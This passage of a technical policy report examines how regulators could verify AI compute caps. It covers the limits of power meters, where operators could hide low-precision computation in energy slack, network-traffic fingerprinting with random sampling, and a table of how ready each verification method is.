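A compute cap depends on the amount of computation as well as its type. Every operation uses energy, so it seems that an energy meter should be able to limit the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why this limit is weak. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. An operator could run its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saved on hidden work:

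hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + O] ÷ r_hidden

D is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that each might use. O is the uncertainty in the energy for everything else, such as idle power, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use.

In measurements of an A100, 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. If the declared work uses 42% of the chip's peak, it performs 131 trillion operations per second and could draw from 144 to 287 watts, a range of 143 watts. Adding 41 watts of uncertainty about idle power brings the total that the verifier can't attribute to a specific use to 184 watts. Hidden 8-bit operations could use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts is enough for about 361 trillion per second. That is 1.16 times the chip's peak 16-bit rate, which is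 possible because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast.

This figure is the worst case, which assumes every uncertainty favours the operator. In a test, one run hid computation equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as a run that hid none. Both figures are too high for a meter alone to enforce a cap.

Additional checks and assumptions reduce the worst case:

| What the verifier adds, one after another | Most hidden compute, as a share of 16-bit capacity |
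|---|---|
| Confirms the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Runs the declared work again to measure its energy, with the clock speed known | 0.34 |
| Assumes the hidden work resembles real language-model calculations | 0.071 |
| Rules out the low idle power of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row is the main obstacle, because no verifier can yet read the clock speed independently of the operator. Without an independent reading, repeating the work leaves the figure at about 1.

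If even the 0.059 figure applied to each of 20,000 A100s, they could perform about 10²⁴ hidden operations in 30 days, the most that the strictest proposed ban would allow. This is a rough extrapolation because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips, read the energy from the chips' own counters, and don't offer a formula for a whole site.

### Fingerprinting network traffic

The gradients that chips exchange stay on a site's internal network, so an observer outside can't see them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording everything that enters or leaves the site instead:

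1. Devices on every cable to the outside world calculate hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator stores the original data.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes and asks for the matching data.
4. A secure facility checks the data and repeats the declared work to see whether it gives the same output. The verifier doesn't see the data itself.

The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If the operator misreported a fraction p of its records, the verifier would find at least one of them in k random checks with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.1%, 3,200 checks give a probability of about 96%, however much traffic there is.

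The devices would also remove places to hide a message, such as the exact timing of data packets. Optical splitters would let both sides watch the hashes without having to trust the same processor, which could matter between rival governments. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found that no single technique is enough to show a chip is free of deliberate flaws when the adversary is highly capable.

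This kind of fingerprinting is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the site, not to detect traffic patterns typical of training. A hidden run could therefore still take place and its model could stay inside. The method also requires physical monitoring of the site, because someone could add another cable or carry out a disk. AI work is also hard to repeat exactly, since the same calculation can give slightly different results each time.

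### What is ready to use

| Check | Status in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation records and meters outside the server | Deployed | The operator controls them |
| Append-only logs and signed readings | Established techniques | They can preserve false readings |
| Secure boot and chip attestation | Deployed on some chips | Physical tampering, and trust in the maker |
| Fleet Intelligence | Deployed, with the neocloud requirement announced | No start date or penalties; no attestation on older chips |
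| Confidential computing | Deployed to protect data | Proving compute totals for large runs needs research |
| Current probe on one chip | Laboratory prototype | Tests on single H200s only |
| Power meter that detects training across a site | Simulation | No test in a real data centre |
| Network fingerprinting | Proposed design | No working device |
| Tamper-proof monitoring processor beside the AI chip | Proposed design | Could take years to make physically secure |

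Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their device in a few months. The monitoring processor Ansari describes would sit in a sealed enclosure, check the data going to and from the AI chip, and erase its secret keys if someone broke in.

On a site that one company controls, physical inspection is the best check available now. Ansari notes that it needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. A regulator could start by leaving its own sensors on a few racks between visits.

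Ansari argues that these systems need to be tamper-evident, like the safeguards on nuclear material, but not unbreakable. This deters tampering only if a broken seal or a missing reading brings a penalty. The regulator could assume that the chips ran at peak throughput during every gap, so a site with 20,000 H100s would use up about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP of its cap if its sensors stopped reporting for six hours.
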